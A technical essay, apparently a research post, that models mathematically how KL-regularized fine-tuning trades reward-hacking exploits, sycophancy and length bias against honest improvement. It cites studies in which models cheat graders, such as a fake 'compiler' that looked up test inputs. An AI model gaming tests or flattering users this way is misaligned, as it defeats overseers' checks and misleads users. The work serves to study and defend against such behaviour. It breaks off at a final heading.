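Let G be the set of gaming outputs and H the set of honest successes, with probabilities pG and pH under the base model. The sets must not overlap, so someone has to decide where mixed cases belong. For example, a run can be both correct and exploitative in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a set of tests for models that use software tools.

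Suppose first that every output in G earns rG and every output in H earns rH. Adding up the posterior over each set gives

π\*(G) = pG · exp(rG/β) / Z and π\*(H) = pH · exp(rH/β) / Z

Dividing one by the other removes Z:

π\*(G) / π\*(H) = (pG/pH) · exp((rG − rH)/β)

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, derives the same formula for pairs of single outputs. The first factor is the odds under the base model. The second reflects the extra reward that the grader gives to gaming, and it grows exponentially as β falls.

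When rewards vary within a set, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs in that set replaces the single exponential:

π\*(G) / π\*(H) = (pG/pH) · E[exp(r/β), over G] / E[exp(r/β), over H]

This average depends heavily on the best outputs in the set. Suppose an exploit earns 1 in 30% of the forms in which the base model writes it and 0 in the rest. Its average reward is 0.3, but at β = 0.1 its averaged exponential is about 6,609, the same as for a strategy that reliably earns 0.88. Fine-tuning can concentrate on the forms that work, which adds only ln(1/0.3) = 1.2 nats of divergence, a penalty of 0.12 units of reward.

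A random audit can deter gaming after fine-tuning much more than a fixed filter that stops the same share of the base model's exploits. If an auditor catches each gaming output with a probability of 70%, whatever its form, and a caught output gets no reward, every form has an expected reward of 0.3. The policy has no better form to concentrate on, so the strategy is worth 0.3.

### The break-even coefficient

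Gaming and honest output are equally likely when the odds are 1. Taking logarithms and solving for β gives the break-even coefficient:

β\* = (rG − rH) / ln(pH/pG)

The denominator is the difference between the costs of the two strategies, so β\* is the extra reward from gaming per extra nat of cost. At β = β\*, the best policy that always games and the best policy that is always honest have the same score (reward minus β times cost).

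Suppose the base model solves a task honestly 2% of the time and games the grader 0.1% of the time. Honest solutions earn a reward of 0.8 because they have small defects, gaming earns 1.0, and everything else earns 0. Always solving the task honestly gives a KL divergence from the base model of 3.9 nats, and always gaming gives 6.9. The two strategies score equally when the KL coefficient is 0.2/ln 20, or about 0.067.

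| β | Honest | Gaming | Other | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 6.7% | 44.1% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 26.7% | 1.2% | 0.84 |
| 0.067 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 26.8% | 73.2% | under 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 1.00 |

Weakening the penalty at first makes both gaming and honest improvement more likely and failure less likely. The honest share peaks at about 75% near β = 0.12 and then shrinks as β falls further, while the average proxy reward keeps rising. As β falls, any output gains probability as long as its reward exceeds the policy's average. Honest solutions have a reward of 0.8, so they become less likely once the average passes 0.8.

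The reward gap has more influence on β\* than the rarity of the exploit, because rarity enters only through a logarithm. Halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 halves β\*. Halving β\* through rarity alone would require the exploit to be 20 times less likely under the base model.

Fixing a single exploit can also achieve little. Suppose the 0.1% consists of three exploits with base rates of 0.06%, 0.03% and 0.01%. If developers fix the grader so that the most common one earns nothing, the cost of gaming rises by only 0.92 nats. At β = 0.05, gaming still makes up 52% of outputs, down from 73%. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on a test suite with three exploitable flaws. When they blocked some of the flaws, the models turned to whatever still earned reward. In Thaman's tests, the most effective single safeguard cut exploits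 by 41.5%, while all the safeguards together cut them by 87.7%, from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success.

### When honest success becomes rare

If the task becomes so hard that the base model solves it honestly only once in a million attempts, and the exploit is unchanged, then at β = 0.1 gaming makes up about 96% of the optimal policy's outputs and honest solutions about 0.01%. At that β, gaming becomes more common than honest solutions once the honest base rate falls below 0.74%. At one in a million, there is no longer a positive break-even coefficient, because the base model is more likely to game the task than to solve it honestly, and gaming also has a higher reward.

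Closing the loophole wouldn't make the policy solve the task at this value of β. If gaming earned no reward, honest solutions would still make up only 0.3% of outputs, and the rest would be failures. This is because always solving the task would earn a reward of 0.8 but incur a KL penalty of 13.8 nats, or 1.38 units of reward.

Thaman ran an experiment similar to this thought experiment on 13 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each task had a standard variant and a hard one, which had more data, a tighter budget and extra hidden checks but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. Every model had a higher exploit rate on the hard variants. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increases from zero were too small to be individually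 significant.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted a hidden solution file and a bug in three puzzle games and varied the difficulty over five levels. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most of the five models and most of the games, though each combination had only ten runs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty programming tasks and similarly found that more models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks. It identified the harder tasks by how widely rewards varied.

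These experiments support the predicted direction but can't test the formula. They measured finished models whose training rewards, penalties and reference models differed or were unknown, and none of the experiments compared a policy with its own base model. A model may also cheat more on hard tasks because it tries an honest approach first and has time to look for other options when that fails.

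Making the exploit harder should have the opposite effect, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) provides some evidence of this. The researchers leaked answers to a model during training, sometimes directly and sometimes as arithmetic, such as "3x3+3" in place of 12. The more steps the arithmetic required, the longer the model took to learn the exploit. With a direct leak, reward was close to its maximum within a few training steps. These results measure the speed of learning, whereas the odds formula describes only the end point.

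### How the outcome depends on β

Whether gaming or honest improvement is more likely at the optimum depends on which has the higher reward and which is more likely under the base model. Only two of the six combinations have a KL coefficient at which both strategies are equally likely.

| | Gaming earns more | Equal rewards | Honest work earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest work likelier under π0** | Honest above β\*, gaming below | Honest at every β | Honest at every β |
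| **Gaming likelier under π0** | Gaming at every β | Gaming at every β | Gaming above β\*, honest below |

A pass/fail test normally gives all passing solutions the same reward, so their relative odds stay as they were in the base model at any β, as with the hard-coded programs earlier. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) emphasizes that lowering β can't make a rare solution more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. If the honest solutions in the worked example also earned 1.0, gaming would make up 4.8% of the successes at every β, and 99.9% on the harder version of the task.

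Training may not preserve these odds on the way to the optimum. Moya and colleagues analyzed idealized gradient training with a pass/fail reward and no penalty. All outputs share the network's parameters, so an update that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones can also make gaming more likely relative to correct answers. A second effect strengthens as gaming becomes a larger share of the accepted answers, because gaming then contributes more of the learning signal. If the sum of the two effects is positive, gaming becomes more likely relative to correct answers, even though both receive the same reward. The first effect can also be negative, and if it outweighs the second, the share of gaming falls.

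When the base model is more likely to game than to succeed honestly, but gaming gets a lower reward, the optimal policy still games only because of the KL penalty. Suppose the base model games 20% of the time for a reward of 0.7 and succeeds honestly 2% of the time for 0.8. The optimal policy produces both equally often at β = 0.043. At β = 0.1 it produces 3.7 gaming outputs for each honest one, and at β = 0.02 it produces about 15 honest outputs for each gaming one. A developer who raised β to reduce gaming would therefore increase it. Moya and colleagues construct a similar example with a related penalty, which pulls the relative probability of two accepted answers back to its base value. If the policy prefers the correct answer more strongly than the base model did, the penalty undoes that improvement.

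At the small KL coefficients that developers often use, a large reward gap can favor gaming even when gaming is extremely rare under the base model. At β = 0.02, a reward gap of 1 offsets a log-probability difference of 50 nats, so gaming would break even with an alternative, honest or not, that is about 5 × 10²¹ times likelier under the base model. On a task that the policy almost never solves, the relevant comparison is between an exploit that passes and an honest attempt that fails, so the gap on a pass/fail test is 1.

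### Improbability is neither difficulty nor harm

A strategy's cost in nats measures how unlikely the strategy is under the base model, not how hard or how bad it is. Suppose one in a million of the base model's attempts at an open problem is a correct proof, and a correct proof earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces a correct proof only about 2% of the time, even though this is the kind of output a developer would most want. At β = 0.05, where the penalty is weaker, it does so 99.8% of the time.

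Sycophancy, or gaming the reward through flattery, is at the other extreme and requires little divergence. If the base model already flatters the user in 30% of its answers, a policy can flatter every time with a KL divergence of 1.2 nats. At β = 0.1 that subtracts 0.12 units of reward, so a modest preference for flattery among the raters would outweigh the penalty.

Difficulty and improbability differ in simpler cases too. Anyone can write down a particular string of forty random digits, but a model that assigns every digit equal probability at each step gives that string an improbability of 92 nats. Conversely, a proof that took mathematicians decades to find may have an improbability close to zero if it appears many times in the training data.

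The KL penalty doesn't depend on how harmful a strategy is, either. If a base model approves half of all payment requests, training it to approve every request adds 0.69 nats of divergence per decision, whatever the sums involved and however many of the requests are fraudulent. Nor does the penalty depend on how general a strategy is. The objective averages over prompts, so a trick that works on 1,000 problems and a skill that solves the same 1,000 problems both incur a penalty on each problem.

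He and colleagues describe both kinds of error. A proxy can rank a worse image above a better one, and the penalty then helps only to the extent that the base model is unlikely to produce the worse image. But if two images score alike and the base model is far less likely to produce one of them, the optimal policy will also rarely produce it, however good it is. He and colleagues conclude that only outputs with misleadingly high scores need a penalty. Applying this requires knowing which scores are misleading, which they estimate from the disagreement between the proxy and other reward models. This method would miss a flaw that all the reward models share.

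*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes a way to make rare good outputs more likely. It uses the break-even condition to raise their rewards until they are as likely as common outputs of similar quality. The method identifies good outputs by their reward, so it would presumably also raise the reward of a rare exploit that fools the grader.

### What a more capable base model changes

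Greater capability can raise both pH and pG, and the effect on gaming depends on which rises by the larger factor. In the hopeful case, pH rises more. If a better base model solves the worked example's task 20% of the time instead of 2%, the KL divergence needed to always be honest falls from 3.9 nats to 1.6. With the exploit unchanged, the share of gaming at β = 0.1 falls from 27% to under 4%. Better solutions may also receive higher reward, which shrinks gaming's reward advantage and removes it if honest work receives the maximum reward.

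*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this argument. Coding agents were given 30 large programming projects, each with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined the same features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest still had one. The gap is an imperfect measure of gaming because it includes honest failures to make features work together as well as deliberate tricks, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs. This matters less for the hopeful argument than it might seem, because a higher pH means fewer honest failures.

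Larger models also gamed less in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters, even with the best reward and the cleanest data. At that size, a reward based only on outcomes still pointed in the wrong direction on average.

The opposing argument is that a more capable model has learned more about how graders fail. One model in *Coding or Cheating?* reasoned that benchmarks usually copy a project as it stood before a bug was fixed, and that the fix might still be in the project's stored history. A model that had never learned how such benchmarks work probably wouldn't look there. If the better base model in the worked example also games 5% of the time instead of 0.1%, gaming accounts for 65% of the outputs at β = 0.1, despite the tenfold improvement in honest success.

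Beigi and colleagues noticed that larger models trained on flawed rewards began to reason explicitly about the grader. In their main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter coding model first became better at judging whether its solutions were correct, then at predicting what the grader would accept, and then at devising exploits. All three abilities improved before gaming became frequent. By the end, the model passed 86% of the flawed tests and 12% of the complete ones. Fine-tuning taught the policy these abilities, but the KL penalty for gaming depends on the base model, which stays fixed. The new knowledge would therefore reduce that penalty only if developers used the trained model as the reference for another round.

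If the base model already solves a task honestly half the time, further capability can reduce the divergence that honest work requires by at most 0.69 nats. For an exploit with a base rate of one in a million, the reduction could be up to 13.8 nats. Further capability therefore has more room to help gaming on easy tasks, but it has just as much room to help honest work on tasks that the base model almost never solves.

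But developers give more capable models harder tasks, which can keep pH low while knowledge of graders accumulates. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the gap between visible and hidden scores among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

A model can also know about an exploit without being likely to use it, and only the likelihood enters the formula. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same pretraining, yet Thaman found exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. If those rates stood in for pG, a policy that always games would have a KL divergence of 5.1 nats with the first model as reference and 2.0 with the second. Roth and colleagues found that two models with similar success rates when they didn't cheat, 58.3% and 56.9%, had hack rates of 9.5% and 25.9%. *Coding or Cheating?*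 reports that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had noticed in earlier ones. Training done after pretraining but before the reference is chosen can therefore matter as much as capability.

Developers can estimate pG and pH by sampling from the reference model on the tasks they plan to use, but a few thousand samples will probably miss an exploit with a base rate of one in a million. With the worked example's rewards and β = 0.02, that exploit would still be slightly more likely at the optimum than honest solutions with a base rate of 2%.

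## Agreement and length: gaming that the base model already finds likely

An instruction-tuned model already agrees with many of its users' mistakes and makes some of its answers longer than necessary. If raters favor agreement or length for its own sake, fine-tuning can exploit that preference by making these behaviors more frequent, without having to discover new ones.

### How far fine-tuning moves a habit

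Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the prompt states or implies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how much sycophancy the optimal policy adds or removes. Its β is the inverse of ours, so a large value in that paper means a weak penalty. The formulas below use our convention.

Let g(x) measure some behavior in the output x. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under the optimal policy, the average of g is E[g(x) · exp(r(x)/β)] / Z, where the expectation runs over the base model's outputs. Subtracting the base model's own average, and remembering that Z is the average of exp(r/β), gives

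change in average g = Cov(g(x), exp(r(x)/β)) / Z

The covariance is positive if outputs that show more of the behavior tend to have larger weights exp(r/β). For a yes/no behavior, the formula becomes

change in frequency = p1 · p0 · (m1 − m0) / Z

Here p1 is the share of the base model's outputs that show the behavior, and p0 is the share that don't. As in the odds formula, m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(r/β) over these two groups. The behavior becomes more common if m1 is larger than m0, and less common if it is smaller. The product p1 · p0 is the variance of a yes/no behavior, so it is largest when half of the base model's outputs show the behavior. Dividing by Z, which equals p1 · m1 + p0 · m0, expresses the difference between m1 and m0 relative to the average of exp(r/β) over all outputs.

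Suppose the base model endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time, the reward is 0.1 higher for endorsing it than for correcting it, and β = 0.1. If the reward for correction is zero, then m0 = 1, m1 = 2.718 and Z = 1.515. The probability of endorsement increases by 0.3 · 0.7 · 1.718 / 1.515 = 0.238, from 30% to about 54%. The average reward rises by 0.024, while the penalty for the 0.12 nats of divergence is only 0.012.

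When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then roughly p1 · p0 times the difference in average reward, divided by β, or 0.21 in the example. Under such weak optimization, sycophancy increases if endorsements have a higher average reward than corrections.

### Decided models and extreme rewards

The product p1 · p0 is largest when the base model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification has almost no effect on a base model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. In the example, a base rate of 0.1% would rise only to 0.27%.

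This protection depends on β, however, because Z changes too. At β = 0.01, the same reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 22,000, which raises its rate from 0.1% in the base model to 96%. A small reward gap leaves a decided model mostly unchanged only if the gap is also small relative to β.

Strong optimization can also reverse the direction of the change in sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which endorsements always receive a reward of 1, while corrections usually receive 0 but occasionally much more. If 1% of corrections receive 2 and the rest receive 0, endorsements have a much higher average reward, and sycophancy increases at any β above about 0.22. Below that value, the rare high-scoring corrections dominate m0, and sycophancy decreases.

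The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose corrections always earn 1, while endorsements earn 2 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. Sycophancy then falls from a base rate of 30% to 14% at β = 1, but rises to 99% at β = 0.1. A developer who compared average rewards or tried only a strong penalty would conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

### From raters to rewards

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the log-odds of raters preferring one answer to another equal the difference between the two rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that if this assumption holds and there is unlimited data, the gap in average reward between endorsements and corrections equals the average log-odds of raters preferring the endorsement. Only pairs with one endorsement and one correction can create the gap.

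The learned reward can favor correction even when raters prefer endorsement in most mixed pairs. If 90% of endorsements beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, raters prefer the endorsement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward favors correction. Real preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which case the reward gap can have the opposite sign to the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that a bias toward endorsement still produces a reward gap in favor of endorsement if the bias is large enough relative to the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

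The bias is toward whatever the user believes, so including both sides of a dispute in the training data doesn't remove it. Raters may favor agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second cause is stronger when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, and that using separate raters would therefore produce less sycophantic models.

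### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor endorsement, using factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and other collections. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

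Endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. Weak optimization should therefore make a model less sycophantic on most prompts.

The researchers next divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-n, which draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The covariance formula also holds exactly for best-of-n when n · U(x)ⁿ⁻¹ replaces exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where U(x) is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than x. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsement had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

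This is a real prediction because the gaps came from another model's answers, written under instructions, but it is a fairly easy one because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. They also found that a version of the instruction-tuned model became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, but that is a single comparison, and none of the experiments varied a KL penalty.

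Newer reward models still sometimes favor agreement with a user who is wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including one that led a widely used ranking, on questions each model scored correctly when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases.

### How much agreement is there before preference training?

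The formula takes the base model's sycophancy as given, and recent studies of openly documented models suggest that it is substantial. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at every stage of training, using three benchmarks. The instruction-tuned versions already had at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

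The formula partly explains why a behavior that is already near its maximum rate increases by only a few percentage points. On a benchmark of political and philosophical opinions, the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 agreed with the user 84.8% of the time. If that rate held for every prompt, always agreeing would require only 0.16 nats of divergence. Preference training raised the rate by 7.2 points to 92.0%, which doubled the odds of agreement. Limited room for increase doesn't explain every result, though. When users disputed correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, Tülu 3 abandoned those answers 50.9% of the time before preference training and 45.1% after it.

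Two further findings make it harder to tell which training stage is to blame. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion benchmark, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from a stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Also, much of the instruction-tuning data came from larger models that had already undergone preference training, so raters' biases may enter the reference model indirectly. A KL penalty would then pull the policy toward those biases.

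In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy is at least two behaviors. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. Every pretrained model gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But when a user merely replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

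The probabilities in the covariance formula are those the base model assigns after reading the whole conversation, including any objections, so a reference model can assign a high probability to a correct answer when asked the question alone and still be likely to abandon it when the user objects. When the user proposed a wrong answer alongside the question, the models with training beyond pretraining adopted it on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's own answer, they adopted it on 61% to 100%, and most of them gave up confident answers almost as readily as uncertain ones.

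The two studies had different results for pretrained models. Yang and colleagues found that these models gave up correct answers at rates of 59% to 78% when users pushed back. But their users offered increasingly elaborate rebuttals, and another model graded the free-text answers, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and measured the probabilities of the answer letters. Both studies found that instruction-tuned models, the usual reference for preference training, capitulate before that training begins.

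### Penalizing agreement directly

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward so that fine-tuning can't increase sycophancy. Among all policies that endorse the user's false belief no more often than the base model does, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum. It turns out to be the optimal policy for a reward that subtracts a fixed amount λ from every endorsement:

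λ = β · ln(m1/m0), or zero if m1 is no larger than m0

In the first example, λ is 0.1, equal to the extra reward for endorsement, and sycophancy returns to 30%. If rewards vary within each group, λ also depends on β. When 1% of endorsements earn 2, no adjustment is needed at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the required λ is 0.54. The adjustment changes the balance between endorsements and corrections but keeps the proportions within each group the same as in the unadjusted optimum, so it interferes little with whatever else the model learns from the reward.

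The correction aims only to keep sycophancy at the base model's level, so a policy that starts from a sycophantic base model stays just as sycophantic. Going below that level takes a larger λ. Because computing a separate λ for each prompt is impractical, Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that keeps sycophancy at the base model's level on average. They did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

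This approach depends on a detector that can recognize when a prompt contains a false belief and when an answer endorses it. Users often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse one by leaving it unchallenged. The policy also trains against the detector, so it can learn phrasings that the detector misses. Distinguishing true beliefs from false ones is hard for current reward models. Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement by deleting a single direction from the models' internal activations, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong users without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. A developer who can already tell which users are wrong also has much of what is needed to reward correct answers directly.

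### Length

The covariance formula also applies to length if g(x) is the number of tokens. If the lengths of the base model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, raising the average by d standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least d²/2 nats. An increase of half a standard deviation therefore requires only 0.125 nats, so even a slight reward for length can outweigh the KL penalty.

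Early evidence came from direct alignment methods, which skip the separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to give r(x) = β · ln(π\*(x)/π0(x)) + β · ln Z. Training then adjusts the policy so that its log-ratio is higher for the answer raters preferred. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains how the best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), develops a length bias. If preferred answers are systematically longer, each update encourages longer answers.

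Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They measured how well the length of a summary alone predicted its log-ratio. Length was a better predictor for the smallest model than for the larger two, and under small KL budgets than under large ones. They hypothesize that a policy with little capacity, or little room to diverge, relies more on simple features. This suggests that a disproportionate share of a tight budget can go to the crudest part of what raters seem to like. It doesn't mean that tighter budgets produced longer summaries, because the measure is relative.

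Rafailov and colleagues added a length term to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's objective to correct for length, but quality still rose and then fell as divergence increased, as Gao and colleagues had found with ordinary reward models. At small divergences, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one.

Since then, developers have trained length bias out of many reward models, sometimes overcorrecting. Fein and colleagues compared short and long versions of the same correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older reward model gave the long versions higher scores, but several newer ones scored them so low that, more often than not, a short wrong answer beat a long correct one. Deleting one internal direction corrected this bias, though it had not corrected the bias toward agreement. In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, the fix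 nearly eliminated the link between length and reward, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) and subtracted reward for every token. With the strongest length penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither change occurred without the length penalty. This is probably because hedging takes words, so penalizing length favors answers that sound certain. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of overconfidence from that of brevity.

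Length and agreement are also linked. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter. By the covariance formula, a reward for brevity would on its own make such endorsements more common. Sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment, so the prediction is unconfirmed. They also surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases and found that none reported enough about the trained policy's other habits to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced.

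### What a stronger penalty holds back

Raising β would have slowed any of these shifts, but it also slows honest improvement, according to the same formula. Suppose the base model checks its calculations 2% of the time on another task, and checking also raises the reward by 0.1.

| | Base model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the user's mistake | 30% | 41.4% | 53.8% |
| Checks its calculations | 2% | 3.3% | 5.3% |

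Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 removes about half of the added sycophancy and about three-fifths of the added checking. Both behaviors have the same reward advantage, so any given β multiplies their odds by the same factor, and the more common behavior gains far more percentage points. A developer has to change the reward or the reference model to treat them differently.

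## Rare exploits: whether low base probability keeps training from finding them

Unlike agreement and length, many ways of fooling a test or a grader are rare in the base model. The KL penalty makes a rare exploit less likely under the optimal policy, but discovery is a separate barrier. Reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only if the policy samples it, however high its reward would be.

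### Cost and discovery

Suppose the base model produces an exploit once in 100,000 outputs. Always using it would add 11.5 nats of divergence, which is a penalty of 0.23 units of reward at β = 0.02. If the exploit turns a failure into a pass worth 1, the optimal policy uses it almost every time on a task that the model can't otherwise solve. A million training samples would contain about ten examples of the exploit, so it would almost certainly appear during training.

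| Base probability | Cost (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.02 | Expected examples in a million samples | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.14 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 0.23 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 16.1 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 0.41 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

For very rare exploits, the difficulty of discovering them is a stronger barrier than the KL penalty. The penalty for adopting an exploit depends on the logarithm of its probability under the base model, while the expected number of examples in a sample is proportional to the probability itself. A one-in-a-billion exploit is 10,000 times rarer than a one-in-100,000 exploit, but its KL penalty is less than twice as large. The optimal policy would still adopt it, even though a million samples would probably contain no example.

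The KL penalty does little to keep training from discovering a rare exploit, because its pull against the exploit starts at zero and grows only as the exploit's log-odds rise. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same pull for an idealized training process. When a rare exploit has become 100 times more common, its log-odds have risen by about 4.6, so at β = 0.02 the penalty offsets only 0.09 units of its reward advantage.

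Finding an exploit once may not be enough to make it common. In a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for each output, gradient ascent on the average reward raises the score of output x at a rate proportional to π(x) · (r(x) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The factor π(x) makes the scores of rare outputs change slowly, even if training averages over every possible output instead of sampling. As long as the rest of the policy stays much the same, a rare exploit with base probability π0(x) takes time roughly proportional to 1/π0(x) to become common.

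Sampling in small groups adds another obstacle. GRPO draws a group of outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, point out that a group with no rare successes can still push probability toward the common ones. Suppose 49% of outputs pass in an ordinary way, 1% pass in a rare way, which could be an exploit or an unusually good solution, and 50% fail. The chance that a group has both passes and failures, but no rare pass, is 49% with two samples, 92% with eight and 8% with 256. Training on such a group reinforces the ordinary passes, and the rare ones can lose probability even as the overall pass rate rises.

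### Which exploit a policy learns first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether developers can predict which loopholes a model will find before training starts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge and only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept empty or formulaic text that contains no answer. They sorted these strings into 14 families. For each judge and family, they measured the false-positive rate, the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted a typical string from that family as a correct answer.

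The original model wrote such strings in only 19 of 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200 across all families. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with strings from each family. They made three versions and rotated the percentages so that each family had each percentage once. This let them separate the effect of a family's starting rate from the effect of the judge's errors.

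Their predictor, exposure, is the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

exposure = N · p · FPR

Here N is the number of responses per step (256 in these runs), p is the family's measured rate in the starting policy, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate. If a family makes up 2% of responses and the judge wrongly accepts half of those, its exposure is 2.56.

The policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the family with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone would have identified the right family in 6 of these runs, and the starting rate alone in 2. The false-positive rate predicted which families the policy would exploit at all almost as well as exposure did. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited family had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of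 the time. The figure was 93.7% for the false-positive rate and 84.7% for the starting rate. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict its safety. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploitable from all three starting policies, while the less accurate model its developers had built it from was exploitable from only one.

Seeding 14 families replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal practice. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two families each, which together replaced 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which the family with higher exposure had either the lower starting rate or the lower false-positive rate. In all six runs, the model exploited the higher-exposure family first. In four of them, this was the more common family, even though the judge accepted it less often. In the other two,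 it was the less common family, because the judge accepted it three times as often.

None of these runs had a KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why the starting rate mattered. Even at β = 0.02, the difference between starting rates of 0.3% and 4.0% would be only 2.6 nats, or 0.05 units of reward. Yet with the main judges, exploitation took off in none of the 112 combinations of run and family at the lowest dose, 2 at the middle dose and 7 at the highest, a trend just short of statistical significance. The timing also fits the discovery explanation, since the number of steps before exploitation began was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, as in the simplified policy with a separate score for each output.

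In three of the six two-family runs, the second exploit family replaced the first 10 to 130 steps after the first had taken off. Each time, the judge accepted the second family more often. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only responses that the judge accepts more often can still gain. Starting probability therefore had the most influence on which exploit came first, but reward had more influence on which one lasted. The second family could take over only if the policy was still sampling it, and in one run a family with a higher false-positive rate had already disappeared.

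### How much protection rarity gives

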